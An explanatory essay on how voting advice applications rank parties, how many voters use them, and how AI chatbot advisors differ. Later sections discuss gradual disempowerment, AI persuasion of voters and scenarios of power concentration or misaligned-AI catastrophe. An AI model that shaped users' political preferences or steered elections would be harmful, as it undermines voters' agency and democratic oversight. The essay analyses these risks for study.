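# How Much Voters Defer to Automated Political Advice, and What That Implies for AI Advisors

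## How voting advice applications work and how AI advisors differ

A voting advice application (VAA) is an online questionnaire that ranks parties or candidates by how closely their answers on policy match the user's. The user clicks "agree" or "disagree" on a few dozen statements about issues such as housing, migration or mortgage tax relief. Dutch voters have had one online since 1998 and German voters since 2002. *Voting Advice Applications* (Garzia, Marschall and colleagues, 2026) cites a September 2025 census that found VAAs in more than 80 countries.

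Voters can now put the same question to an AI advisor, a general-purpose conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that they consult about a political choice. More and more voters were doing so, according to *AP warns* (2025), a statement that the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, issued a week before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. Political scientists have studied how VAAs affect voters for about two decades, but chatbots for only a few years. The VAA research is therefore the best available guide to how far people let a machine influence their vote, though an imperfect one, because VAAs and chatbots produce recommendations in very different ways.

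### How a VAA produces its ranking

Makers of a VAA begin months before the election by choosing its statements. StemWijzer, the most popular Dutch VAA, belongs to ProDemos, a non-partisan foundation that the Dutch interior ministry and parliament partly subsidise. Its editors draw up a longlist of 60 to 70 statements from voter polls, party platforms and news coverage, according to StemWijzer's *Frequently asked questions*. The German Wahl-O-Mat, which the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) runs, begins with a workshop. About 20 to 25 young and first-time voters draft 80 to 100 statements with advice from experts, according to *In use millions of times*, an account by 3pc, the site's design agency.

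For both tools, the parties then give their own position on each statement, and the makers or outside political scientists check the replies. If a reply does not fit the party's platform, the makers go back to the party. *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects*, by Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues, notes that other VAAs use expert surveys or records of votes in parliament instead of asking the parties.

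The makers then cut the list to 30 statements for StemWijzer and 38 for Wahl-O-Mat. They favour statements that divide the parties, since one that nearly every party accepts cannot help a voter choose between them. They also try to cover a broad range of topics. The result measures agreement on the issues the parties were arguing about when the makers compiled the list. It may omit an issue that became prominent in the last fortnight of the campaign, or one that matters a great deal to a particular voter but appears in few party platforms.

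The user's part is short. StemWijzer offers three answers to each statement (agree, disagree, neither), while some other VAAs use a five-point scale. After the last statement, the user can mark the issues that matter most, and those count double. *Exploring Their Options* (Jensen, Isotalo and Tromborg, 2026) tracked 1,011 Danes as they used an 18-statement VAA on a newspaper's website. The median user answered all the statements in 144 seconds, or eight seconds each.

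The software then scores every party against the user's answers and lists the parties by score. Users can usually open a party to see where they agree with it and how it explains its positions. If the top scores on StemWijzer are within 5% of each other, the user can respond to three to five extra statements in a tie-breaker that the site calls a shootout.

### The same answers, different winners

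Much depends on the scoring step, as a small example shows. A voter rates three statements on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree), answering 5, 4 and 1. Party A's positions are 5, 4 and 4, and party B's are 3, 2 and 1. Party A matches the voter on the first two statements but is three points away on the third. Party B is two points away on each of the first two and matches the voter on the third.

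A common way to measure closeness is city-block distance, which adds up the gaps on all the issues:

distance = w₁ × |v₁ − p₁| + w₂ × |v₂ − p₂| + w₃ × |v₃ − p₃|

Here v is the voter's answer, p the party's position and w the weight of the issue, normally 1. Party A's distance is 0 + 0 + 3 = 3, and party B's is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4. The party with the smaller distance ranks first, so A is ahead of B. If the voter marks the third issue as especially important, its weight rises to 2. Party A's distance then becomes 6 while party B's stays at 4, so B ranks first even though the voter's answers and the parties' positions are the same.

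The voter chooses the weights but not the formula, which can also reverse the order. Straight-line distance squares the gaps, adds them and takes the square root, so it counts one large disagreement more heavily than two moderate ones. By that measure, B is closer from the start.

StemWijzer and Wahl-O-Mat use neither formula in quite this form. StemWijzer gives a party one point for every answer identical to the user's, or two if the user marked the issue as important. Wahl-O-Mat has a gentler rule, set out in bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022): two points for the same answer, one point if either the user or the party is neutral and the other is not, and none for opposite answers. Weighted statements count double, skipped ones drop out, and the party's score is its percentage of the points it could have earned. Applied to the three-issue example, with 4 and 5 read as "agree", 3 as "neutral" and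 1 and 2 as "disagree", the rules give these results:

| Matching rule | All issues equal | Third issue counts double |
|---|---|---|
| City-block distance | A 3, B 4: A first | A 6, B 4: B first |
| Straight-line distance | A 3.0, B 2.8: B first | A 4.2, B 2.8: B first |
| StemWijzer points | A 2, B 1: A first | A 2, B 2: tie |
| Wahl-O-Mat score | A 67%, B 50%: A first | A 50%, B 63%: B first |

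Single gaps matter less with 30 or 38 statements than with three, but the choice of rule can still change the advice. In *The design effects of voting advice applications*, Louwerse and Rosema (2014) tested different rules on real users' StemWijzer answers. A majority of those users would have received different advice if StemWijzer had used another spatial model, meaning another way of placing voters and parties in a policy space and measuring the distance between them. The choice of method also changed how often each party ranked first across all users.

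There is no correct rule for weighing disagreements, because whether one deep disagreement is worse than two mild ones is a political question. The makers have to answer it on the user's behalf, but they can publish how they calculate the results. The bpb provides a complete example that anyone can check by hand. A user skips two of 38 statements and gives double weight to seven, which leaves a maximum of 86 points. Four parties earn 54, 49, 34 and 29 points, so the best match is 62.8%.

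### How many voters use them

The first StemWijzer, published in 1989, was a booklet of 60 quotations from party platforms with a scoring table that readers used to work out their own results, according to ProDemos' *About the StemWijzer*. A floppy-disk version followed for the 1991 provincial elections. The first online edition, in 1998, drew only 6,500 users, but use jumped to about 2 million completions in 2002. By the 2023 parliamentary election, the count had passed 9 million.

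Wahl-O-Mat has grown similarly. Germans used it about 26 million times before the federal election of February 2025, up from 21.3 million in 2021, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 übertrifft bisherigen Nutzungsrekord deutlich* (2025). Its use has also grown in state elections. The Saxony-Anhalt edition passed 1 million uses in September 2026, up from roughly 488,000 ten years earlier, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Landtagswahl in Sachsen-Anhalt erreicht 1 Million Nutzungen* (2026).

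These figures count sessions, which are easily mistaken for people. StemWijzer's website states that 9.1 million people used it in 2023, while ProDemos' *StemWijzer voor de Tweede Kamerverkiezing gelanceerd* (2025) says, more carefully, that users completed the questionnaire 9.1 million times. One person may fill it in again with different answers, or try it at home and once more with friends. Adding up the sessions of several VAAs also counts the same voters repeatedly. *Just can't get enough*, a study of 3,696 VAA users during Austria's 2024 election, found that 70% had used more than one. Dividing Wahl-O-Mat's 26 million uses by the roughly 60 million eligible voters Germany had in 2025 would suggest that over 40% of them used it. The real share is probably lower, but session counts cannot show by how much.

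Surveys give a better estimate of how many people use voting advice applications (VAAs), because they collect answers from individuals. *How Many People Use Voting Advice Applications* (Garzia and Ferreira da Silva, 2026) pools post-election surveys from 48 elections in 15 democracies between 2003 and 2024. In the most recent elections covered, the share of people who reported using a VAA ranged from 20% in Switzerland to 68% in Finland, both in 2023. In Scandinavia and the Netherlands, a majority of the voting-age population reported using one. Use has risen in nearly every country and is highest where many parties compete and the choice is hardest.

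The survey figures also have weaknesses. Election studies tend to add a question about VAAs only once the tools have become popular, so countries where few people use them are likely to be missing. The question's wording differs from country to country. The German study dropped the question after 2013, so it can't be used to check the recent Wahl-O-Mat record. The Finnish figure needs some caution because Germann and colleagues put recent use there at only about one voter in three.

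The Netherlands has both survey figures and session counts for its 2023 and 2025 elections. *Veelstemmig*, by Huijsmans, Harteveld and colleagues, reports that 62% of respondents in the national election study said they had filled in a VAA in 2023, and 55% in 2025. StemWijzer completions fell over the same period from 9.1 million to just over 8 million, according to ProDemos' *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). Both measures dropped by a little over a tenth, so session counts may be a fair guide to whether use is rising or falling, even though they are a poor measure of how many voters are involved.

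VAA users also tend to be younger, better educated and more interested in politics than the electorate as a whole. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva estimate that a 60-year-old is about 20 percentage points less likely to use a VAA than a 30-year-old, and that people with tertiary education are about 20 points more likely to use one than those with only primary schooling. Any effect of VAA advice on an election has to come through this group.

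### What changes with an AI advisor

Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote may get a reply that resembles a VAA result, with a party's name and some reasons, but the chatbot has gone through hardly any of the steps a VAA uses to produce one.

An AI advisor has no fixed list of statements. The conversation covers whatever the voter brings up and whatever the system adds, so two people with identical opinions can have different conversations and end up with different parties. The advantages are that a voter who cares about one local hospital can ask about it, and one who agrees with a proposal "only if the rich pay for it" can say so. StemWijzer advises users in that position to read the parties' explanations or perhaps choose "no opinion". But nobody has checked that the topics in the chat are balanced between left and right, or that they distinguish the parties at all.

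Parties have not supplied their positions to AI chatbots. The language model behind a chatbot draws on patterns in its training text and often on web pages it retrieves during the conversation. It may have more information about a large, much-discussed party than about a small or new one. A party that objects to its placement in StemWijzer can raise this with the editors before launch. With a chatbot, the party would first have to find out how the system describes it to users, in conversations the party cannot see.

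AI advisors also differ in how they match voters to parties. Their developers publish general guidelines on how the systems should handle political topics, but no formula for turning a voter's opinions into a party recommendation. The model generates its answer word by word, and rephrasing the question or asking it again can produce a different one. Any explanation of the choice is also generated text and may not describe how the model made it. Outsiders can only test such a system as a black box, by giving it the opinions of many invented voters and looking for patterns in its answers. The Dutch authority did something close to this when it compared four chatbots with StemWijzer and its rival Kieskompas, and it judged the chatbots' advice unreliable.

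A chatbot may also have personal information about the user. Several leading AI systems can carry information over from earlier conversations, so a system asked about the election may already have details of the user's job, debts or health. These details could improve the advice, for example by leading the system to mention a tax proposal that affects this user in particular. They could also lead it to guess the user's politics from their circumstances. A VAA cannot do this because it has only the user's answers to its own statements. StemWijzer, for example, builds no profile, sets no tracking cookies, and keeps answers for research only with the user's permission.

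The last difference is when people use the tool and what they use it for. Most voters use a VAA only in the few weeks before an election; the federal Wahl-O-Mat of 2025 opened on 6 February for a vote on 23 February. People use the same chatbot all year to write letters, plan trips or understand a medical result. By the time they ask it about politics, it may have given them hundreds of useful answers, none of which is evidence that it can match voters to parties. Experiments are needed to show whether the trust people gain from these other uses carries over to political advice.

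Some VAAs overlap with AI advisors. Researchers have built VAAs that keep a fixed set of statements but include a chatbot that can explain them when users ask. Garzia and colleagues summarise three experiments in which such chatbots reduced users' confusion compared with a standard VAA.

### Influence, learning, persuasion and deference

Voting advice applications and AI advisors can both change votes, and how they do so matters. Influence is the broadest term and means any change in a voter's preference or vote that the advice caused, whether by teaching, arguing or recommending. The change is relative to what the same voter would have done without the advice.

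Suppose the voter in the three-issue example had planned to vote for party B, saw party A at the top of the list, and voted for A. A television debate may already have changed her mind, in which case the advice had no influence. She may have discovered from the list that A agreed with her on two of the three issues, which is learning, because she knew more about the parties but her opinions stayed the same. A's explanation of its position on the third issue may have changed her opinion, which is persuasion. Or she may have seen A in first place and voted for it without further thought.

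Only this last case is deference, the kind of influence where the voter adopts the recommendation because the advisor gave it, without weighing the reasons. The ballot looks the same in all four cases, so a changed vote is weak evidence of deference, even when an experiment has shown that the advice caused the change. Better evidence would show whether the voter looked at the reasons, could repeat them afterwards, or would have dropped the recommendation if she had learned that it rested on a mistake.

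An unchanged vote doesn't show that the advice had no effect, either. A wavering supporter of party B who sees B at the top of the results may stay with it because of the advice. Germann and colleagues point out that VAAs can make some users surer of their choice and move others away from theirs, so the average effect on vote switching could be positive, negative or zero. A study that counts only switchers can miss both kinds of influence.

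Learning and deference are hard to separate with a VAA, because the ranking is also information about the voter. "Party A agrees with you most" is a reason to vote for A, though a weak one, and it is based on her own answers. The Oxford handbook chapter *Voting Advice Applications* (2018) is aptly subtitled "The Power of Self-Persuasion". A voter who blindly follows the ranking trusts the makers' choice of statements and their arithmetic, but the opinions are her own. If she blindly follows a chatbot instead, she may be trusting its selection of issues, its account of the parties and its unstated judgement of what matters. The chatbot can also teach, argue and recommend in a single reply, which makes it harder for researchers to tell afterwards which of the three influenced the voter.

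Many people use advice selectively, meaning they consult it but act on it only when it fits an existing preference or settles an open choice. When Jensen and colleagues asked their Danish participants for their main reason to use a VAA, 34% wanted to check whether their own party agreed with them and 25% wanted to find out whom to vote for. The rest mostly wanted to learn about the parties' opinions. A voter who finds her own party at the top and votes for it has voted as the VAA recommended, but would have done so anyway. Votes can therefore match the advice closely even when hardly anyone defers to it.

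## The case that voters stay in charge of automated advice

There are two main arguments that automated advice leaves voters in control of their votes. The shortcut argument is that advice serves the voter's own ends, because she supplies the opinions and the tool does the tedious work of finding the party that shares them. The minimal-effects argument is that voters are hard for anyone to sway. These arguments are in tension, because if advice changes hardly any votes, it can't be helping many people to vote better.

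### Advice as a shortcut

The shortcut argument starts from rational ignorance, an idea that goes back to the economist Anthony Downs in 1957. Learning where the parties stand takes time, and a single vote almost never decides an election. Suppose a voter would be €10,000 better off under one party than under its rival, and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding which wins. Knowing which to choose is then worth one cent to her (€10,000 ÷ 1,000,000). Reading a dozen party platforms would take her days, so she has no selfish reason to do it.

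A VAA cuts the time needed drastically, to a median of 144 seconds for the Danish users mentioned earlier. Even that is too long by the strict arithmetic, since it is worth 60 cents to someone who values an hour at €15. People who use VAAs must have some other motive, such as curiosity or a sense of duty. The argument holds even if voters aren't purely selfish, as long as they give politics limited time and get more out of a VAA in that time than out of anything else they might do.

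Automated advice is supposed to give voters higher congruence, meaning a closer fit between their policy positions and those of the party they vote for. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, cite several studies that found lower congruence among less informed voters. They measure congruence as the negative of the weighted city-block distance described earlier, so a higher score means a closer match. By definition, a tool that always picks the party with the highest score will raise the congruence of anyone who follows its advice and switches from a worse match. Evidence is needed only on whether the tool has the parties' positions right and whether people follow its advice.

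Voters used shortcuts long before VAAs. A factory worker might have backed the social democrats because her union did. Atkinson and Saproza argue that such cues have probably become less useful as the ties between social groups and parties have weakened, which leaves room for a tool to replace them.

Research on party cues, which tell people where a party stands on a policy, suggests that people don't follow shortcuts blindly. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review of the evidence on generative AI and elections, concludes that these cues mostly lead people to behave as if they were better informed. People stop following their party when it strays too far from their own views or interests, and they remain open to arguments. If they treat the ranking from a voting advice application (VAA) the same way, they will use it when they have nothing better and drop it when it looks wrong.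 *Quality Not Quantity* (Frese, Hix and Lachat, 2025) provides some direct support for this. It found that a VAA in the 2024 European elections steered votes towards users' top-ranked parties without making people switch more often.

Atkinson and Saproza extend the argument to AI advisors. VAAs mainly attract people who already follow politics and need the least help. Chatbots are already part of search engines and messaging apps, and anyone who can write a message can use one, so they could reach people who would never look for a VAA. Those people may also have the most to gain. When the researchers had Google's Gemini advise German survey respondents, the potential rise in congruence was largest among those least interested in politics.

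It is still unclear whether chatbots will reach these voters. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and tax forms may be no more interested in discussing politics with it than in filling in a VAA. Simon and Altay cite 2024 survey results in which only 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics, though the share has probably risen since.

Some people also doubt that drawing in uninterested voters is a gain. In *Voting Advice Applications and Political Theory* (2014), the political philosophers Anderson and Fossen discuss Jason Brennan's view that people who vote without understanding the issues are reckless, because they may harm others by helping elect bad politicians. Anderson and Fossen knew of no study at the time showing that completing a VAA made people both more likely to vote and better informed.

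A more serious difficulty is that rational ignorance applies to the advisor too. A voter with no selfish reason to study the parties also has no selfish reason to study how a tool scores them. Yet a shortcut serves her ends only if it is accurate, and the voters who most need one are badly placed to notice when it isn't. VAAs usually make their scoring public, so voters can leave the checking to political scientists. A chatbot provides no formula for them to check, and Atkinson and Saproza could not identify the source of the biases they found in Gemini's recommendations.

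### Why voters are hard to move

Even a voter who gets excellent advice may have good reasons to ignore it. Many people form an attachment to a party early in life, which shapes how they interpret political news. Others prefer a different party's leader, or want to punish their closest party for its record in government. Atkinson and Saproza note that their comparison on three policy issues could not capture the damage that Germany's Free Democrats suffered from being in the last coalition government, or the stigma of voting for the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). Some people also vote tactically. German parties generally need 5% of the national vote to enter parliament, so a supporter of a party polling at 3% may choose a larger one that will win seats.

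The best evidence that such ties prevent persuasion comes from American campaigns. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new studies. In most, a campaign contacted randomly chosen voters by post, by phone or on the doorstep, and researchers compared their choices with those of voters it had not contacted.

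Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on candidate choice in a general election was zero. From earlier studies, they estimated that contact in the last two months won over about one voter in 800, or one in 175 at the most optimistic. When they added their own studies, the estimated average effect of calls and doorstep conversations in that period was 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 1.7).

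Contact earlier in the year did change minds, but only for a while. In Ohio in August 2016, canvassers raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 percentage points. When the researchers surveyed the same voters again closer to election day, the effect had vanished. In the autumn, the same canvassing programme had no measurable effect on the Senate race.

Kalla and Broockman think such results occur because rival messages make each other redundant. In their view, by the last weeks of a campaign voters have heard both sides, remembered what they care to remember and fallen back on the party label. For their data, they reject the common explanation that rival campaigns cancel each other out. An opposing campaign did not know which voters were in the experiment, so it couldn't have aimed its reply at them alone, and any real effect would still have shown up as a difference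 between the groups.

Cancellation between rival campaigns can still matter to an election result. In *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem*, Persily (2026) argues that AI will help challengers with little money compete with well-funded incumbents. If both sides persuade equally well, many people may change their votes (a large gross shift) while the parties' totals barely move (a small net shift). That reasoning applies to rival campaigns, but if millions of voters consult the same few AI advisors, and all of those advisors favour the same party, there may be nothing to cancel the effect.

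Simon and Altay use the minimal-effects research to argue against alarm about AI. They also cite an experiment that showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with very little effect. In their view, AI influenced the 2024 elections far less than many people predicted, and much less than politicians' willingness to lie and break norms did.

Felix Simon, one of the two, accepts that AI can persuade. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he calls the experimental evidence real and persuasiveness the "easy" part. The harder parts, he argues, are getting someone's attention and then shifting a view they already hold. In an earlier article, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he also says that researchers had paid people to talk to the chatbots, and that people may discount or avoid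 a chatbot they distrust.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, came to a similar view in November, that AI systems beat expert human persuaders in studies but there is no evidence of such persuasion in the real world. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because researchers rarely see people's private conversations with chatbots, let alone compare them with a control group.

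It is also unclear how far findings about campaigns apply to advice. Campaigns contact people who did not ask to hear from them, while a voter who asks a chatbot which party to choose is already paying attention. Her existing views may be less of an obstacle in a country with many parties, where switching between two left-wing parties is a much smaller step than switching from Democrat to Republican. Kalla and Broockman themselves found larger effects in contests without party labels to guide voters. Campaign contact shifted votes by an average of 3.2 percentage points on ballot measures and 4.5 points in primaries, although the margin of error for primaries included zero.

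One of their exceptions closely resembles a VAA. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find people who shared its position. Many did not realise that the Republican senator didn't consistently support abortion rights. The group sent them a mailer correcting this, which shifted their votes by about 4 percentage points. Kalla and Broockman caution that the result could be a fluke, and they expect such cases to be rare, partly because most people do not answer the surveys that campaigns need to find persuadable voters. VAA users, however, volunteer their opinions and then see where their own party disagrees with them. The minimal-effects research may therefore understate what advice can do, especially for people who are wrong about where their party stands.

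### Is choosing a party like shopping?

Both arguments start from the premise that the voter's existing opinions should be protected. In *What's the Point of Voting Advice Applications?*, Anderson and Fossen (2014) question that premise. They argue that the "matching model" behind VAAs depends on a social choice conception of democracy, in which elections serve to add up preferences that citizens already have. Other conceptions of democracy lead to different views of what a voter lacks and what would help her.

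Anderson and Fossen accept that telling people where the parties stand seems uncontroversial as far as it goes. Deliberative democrats, however, see politics as a shared effort to solve problems, and think a person's preference is a good guide to policy only if she has considered it with other people's perspectives in mind. A voter might oppose a new asylum centre because she has heard only one side of the dispute. A VAA would match her with a party that shares her view, without giving her any reason to reconsider it. A more accurate match would just reflect more faithfully an opinion she might have dropped after talking to a neighbour. Makers who also use the answers as a kind of opinion poll have another reason not to change her mind, because that would spoil their data.

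Agonistic theorists, who hold that the terms of political debate should always be open to challenge, worry instead that citizens accept the choices on offer too readily. Because VAA makers favour statements that divide the parties, a user is unlikely to notice a policy that no party proposes.

Matching also best fits the view that representatives are delegates who should carry out voters' wishes. People who see them as trustees, elected to use their own judgement, will want to know about candidates' competence and principles as well as their policy positions.

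Participatory democrats make the comparison with shopping. Anderson and Fossen quote the political theorist Carole Pateman, who holds that "citizens are not at all like consumers" because they have a right to take part in decisions about their collective life. Picking a party from a ranked list gives citizens no say in what is on the list.

Defenders can reply that nobody offers a VAA as a substitute for the rest of democratic life. Atkinson and Saproza say that voters have reasons for choosing a party that go well beyond the issues in their study. A person can argue with colleagues for months and then use a VAA to find the party that fits the opinions she has ended up with. Defenders can also ask who would decide whether her opinions are well considered. A tool that did not accept her answers as given would have more authority over her than one that did.

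Anderson and Fossen don't rule out this reply. They take no position on which conception of democracy is right, and they allow that the assumptions behind matching "might be vindicated". They want the tools' makers to defend those assumptions openly, because a tool can treat every party fairly and still be biased toward one view of what democracy is for.

Some researchers have responded by changing the tool. Kamoen and Liebrecht (2026), in *Stimulating deliberative democracy through Voting Advice Applications*, studied the effect of adding argument summaries to a VAA so that users could weigh the arguments before answering. An AI advisor could go further by making the case for the other side and asking the voter why she holds her view.

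That would answer the deliberative objection better than a ranked list can, but it would also weaken the shortcut argument, which depends on the voter having her own opinions before the advice begins. An advisor that helps her form those opinions and then finds a party to match them influences her political goals as well as her choice of party.

### What each argument predicts

Much of the dispute with Anderson and Fossen is about values, and no count of changed votes can settle it. The shortcut and minimal-effects arguments, by contrast, lead to predictions that researchers can test:

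| | Shortcut argument | Minimal-effects argument |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | Potentially large where voters know little about the parties | Small on average, and mostly gone by election day |
| Who changes their vote | Undecided and poorly informed voters | The few with weak party ties or no settled choice |
| Direction of change | Towards parties closer to the voter on policy | Mostly between similar parties |
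| Response to a visible error | Voters drop the recommendation | Few voters had followed it in the first place |
| Evidence against it | Voters follow advice that takes them further from their own views | Lasting changes among voters who had a firm choice |

An effect on undecided voters is compatible with both arguments, so it cannot show which is right. Better evidence comes from voters who already support a party and learn that another is closer to their views. If many of them switch and don't switch back, that is strong evidence against the minimal-effects argument, but it is consistent with the shortcut argument as long as the new party really is a better match.

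It is harder to test whether voters use advice as a means to their own ends. A voter who accepts an inaccurate match may have had no way to spot the mistake, and trusting a tool that is usually right can be sensible. Sticking with a recommendation after learning that it rested on a mistake, the sign of deference described earlier, is stronger evidence.

Both arguments also apply to one election at a time, so they don't show how years of good advice would affect people's own political judgement. That effect is the concern behind gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control to AI by willingly giving it up a little at a time.

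## The case that voters could willingly give up political agency

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the term, is mostly about institutions and contains little about individual voters. It examines what could happen to economies, governments and culture as AI takes over the work people do in them. It concludes that people could permanently lose their influence over all three, even if no AI system or dictator ever seizes power. Applying this argument to voting advice requires premises that are not in the paper.

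### Why governments need people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that large institutions serve human interests fairly well, but not automatically. People keep them doing so partly by deliberate action, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also have to take people into account because they need people in order to run. A government gets much of its money by taxing people's work, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and employed. It also depends on officials, police and soldiers, who use their own judgement and may refuse an order they find outrageous.

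This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. The closest cases are rentier states, which live on income from oil or other natural resources. Their rulers need less from their citizens, so they often give them less say.

AI could put other governments in a similar position. Suppose AI companies came to pay most of a country's taxes, and AI systems processed its benefit claims, drafted its laws and did much of its policing. The government would lose little if its citizens were badly educated or unhappy. Countries would find it hard to resist this shift, because one that kept slower human staff might fall behind its rivals. Changes in one area would also speed up changes in others. For example, a company that earns more with fewer workers has more money to lobby for rules that suit it. People could still vote, but their votes would have very little influence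 on what the government did.

Elections give a government a reason to please voters, whoever pays the taxes, but only if leaders who lose step down. They do so partly because officials, soldiers and taxpayers would stop cooperating with them if they stayed. If machines did these people's work, leaders could more easily ignore a defeat.

In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that states may lose their incentive to look after citizens, but he doubts that everyone would lose power. He argues that if AI systems reliably do what their owners want, the politicians and executives in charge of them should be able to stay in control. He guesses that such systems disempowering all of humanity is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Rule by a small elite would hardly be better for ordinary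 voters, who would lose their say either way.

### From advice to lost agency, premise by premise

When Kulveit and colleagues discuss political advice, they have politicians in mind, who "may increasingly look to AI systems for advice on what legislation to pass". The argument can be extended to voters in five premises:

1. AI advice is better than what most voters would find out for themselves, or at least easier to get. This is an extension: Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace much human thinking, but they do not apply the point to voters' choices.
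2. Each voter gains by using the advice. The paper states the general principle, that people and organisations adopt AI because it benefits them individually. Its application to voters is an extension.
3. Voters' habits and skills adjust, and they become less able to choose without the advisor. The paper states that societies may invest less in human skills as AI replaces them. Political judgement is an extension.
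4. Voters come to form their political preferences with the advisor. The paper states that culture shapes what people want and how they vote, and that AI may produce more and more of that culture. The idea that an advisor could do this in conversation is an extension.
5. Elections then carry less independent human judgement. This is an extension too. The paper does predict that elections may steer less, but because governments stop depending on people.

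If all five are true, citizens keep the right to vote but lose much of their political agency, meaning their capacity to form political judgements, act on them and hold those in power to account.

Voters are under less pressure to adopt AI than companies are. A company that refuses to use AI may lose customers to one that does, while a voter who reads the party platforms herself loses only time. By the earlier calculation on rational ignorance, a better choice of party may be worth a cent to her, so she would use an AI advisor mainly for convenience. Someone who enjoys following politics has little reason to start using one.

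Later work makes the claim about skills more directly. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that citizens who leave opinion formation to language models may develop less coherent preferences and become less able to reason for themselves. It recommends that AI tools be opt-in and offer several options instead of one recommendation. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a vicious circle in which people delegate decisions, lose the capacity to make them, and so become unable to challenge the system that makes them instead. These are predictions, and testing whether they hold for voters requires evidence about what people do after taking advice.

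An AI advisor differs most from a VAA on the premise about preferences. A VAA takes the user's answers as given, so researchers can compare its recommendation with opinions she held beforehand. Suppose a chatbot talks a tenant out of her support for rent control and then recommends a party that opposes it. Her congruence with that party is high, so by the usual measure the advice was good. The measure can't show whether she changed her mind for good reasons or because the chatbot left out the other side.

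Not every kind of influence supports the conclusion about elections. If voters mostly learn from the advice, their votes contain more of their own judgement than before. The argument requires something closer to deference, or persuasion that voters can't assess. This failure also differs from the one *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, in which citizens may know exactly what they want but the government has stopped needing them. In this case the government still obeys the voters, who have taken their wishes from an advisor. Both could happen at once, but a perfectly independent advisor would not make the government need its citizens again, and voters could still take their wishes from an advisor even if the government respected every election result.

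### Why agreeing to each step is not agreeing to the outcome

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to "voluntarily grant" AI systems more and more power. Even people who agree to every step could still reasonably object to where they end up, because each person agrees only to her own use of the advice, while the outcome depends on what everyone does.

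Suppose a million people choose between two parties, one of which would serve them all better. Each voter decides alone and has a 55% chance of picking the better party, and their mistakes are unrelated. About 550,000 people then vote for the better party, and it is practically certain to win. The Marquis de Condorcet set out this reasoning, now known as the jury theorem, in 1785.

Now suppose voters can use a free AI advisor that picks the better party 80% of the time and gives everyone the same answer. Any voter who follows it raises her own chance of being right from 55% to 80%. But if everyone follows it, the better party loses whenever the advisor is wrong. That happens in one election in five, which is more often than the better party lost when voters decided for themselves.

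The damage starts well before everyone has joined in. When the advisor is wrong, the better party gets votes only from people who don't follow it. If f is the share of voters who do, its vote share is:

0.55 × (1 − f)

This drops below one half once f exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, because the other voters can no longer outvote the advisor's mistakes. A voter who foresees this can't prevent it by giving up the advisor, since her one vote won't change the result and her own choice would become less accurate. Everyone might prefer an election without the advisor, but no voter has a reason to be the first to stop using it.

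Real voters share newspapers and prejudices, so their mistakes aren't independent, and an electorate without AI is less reliable than the model assumes. If voters on their own were right less than half the time, following the advisor would help everyone. Several advisors that made unrelated mistakes would do much less harm than a single one. In much of politics, no party is better for everyone. The model shows that sensible individual choices can add up to an outcome nobody agreed to, but not how likely that is.

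Consent can also weaken over time. Someone trying an AI advisor for the first time can compare its advice with her own view of the parties. After relying on it for ten years, she may have no separate view, and the advisor may have helped shape her idea of what good advice is. Her agreement to continue is then weaker evidence that the arrangement suits her. People who never used the advisor also have to live under the government it helped elect, even though they never agreed to the arrangement.

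### Old dependence, new exits and better votes

Critics can point out that voters have always relied on other people's judgement. Few voters could explain how a central bank sets interest rates. Someone who questions a chatbot for half an hour may think more for herself than a factory worker who followed her union's advice.

The reasoning of Kulveit and colleagues suggests that users have less control over a chatbot than members have over a union or party. Unions and parties need their members, who can withhold their dues or vote the leaders out. A chatbot's users can switch to another one, but they have no vote on how it describes the parties. Newspaper readers never had one either, so this is a difference of degree. The number of advisors may matter more, because dozens of newspapers, churches and unions give conflicting advice, while most voters may end up using the same two or three AI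 systems.

People can also stop deferring to AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster with little resistance. He argues that feedback in their scenario only makes things worse, whereas disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites, the English textile workers who fought power looms in 1811–1812, to recent strikes in the creative industries over the use of AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people having lost their influence and having no realistic way to regain it, so dependence alone doesn't qualify. Davidson adds that a slow process gives people time to understand the problem and respond, perhaps with AI's help.

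Voters can drop an advisor more easily than a government can replace the software that runs its tax office. Reported VAA use in the Netherlands fell between 2023 and 2025, so people's attachment to such tools does not always grow with each election. But the Luddites knew what they stood to lose, while a voter whose judgement has weakened may notice only that choosing a party has become easier, and so see little reason to protest. The reply is strongest if independent researchers keep measuring the effects on voters, because voters may not notice them.

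Good advice might even give citizens more control over government. If people know which party plans to close their hospital, politicians have a stronger reason to keep it open. Davidson thinks that giving everyone an AI that actively represented their political interests could solve many of the problems with overseeing an AI-run state. Kulveit and colleagues also include AI delegates among their possible remedies.

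The jury model supports this reply only if voters' mistakes remain unrelated. Under that condition, an advisor that raised each voter's accuracy from 55% to 60% by explaining the issues would make the electorate more reliable. The harm in the model comes from voters copying a common answer. Whether AI advice strengthens or weakens democratic control therefore depends on both how people use it and how accurate it is.

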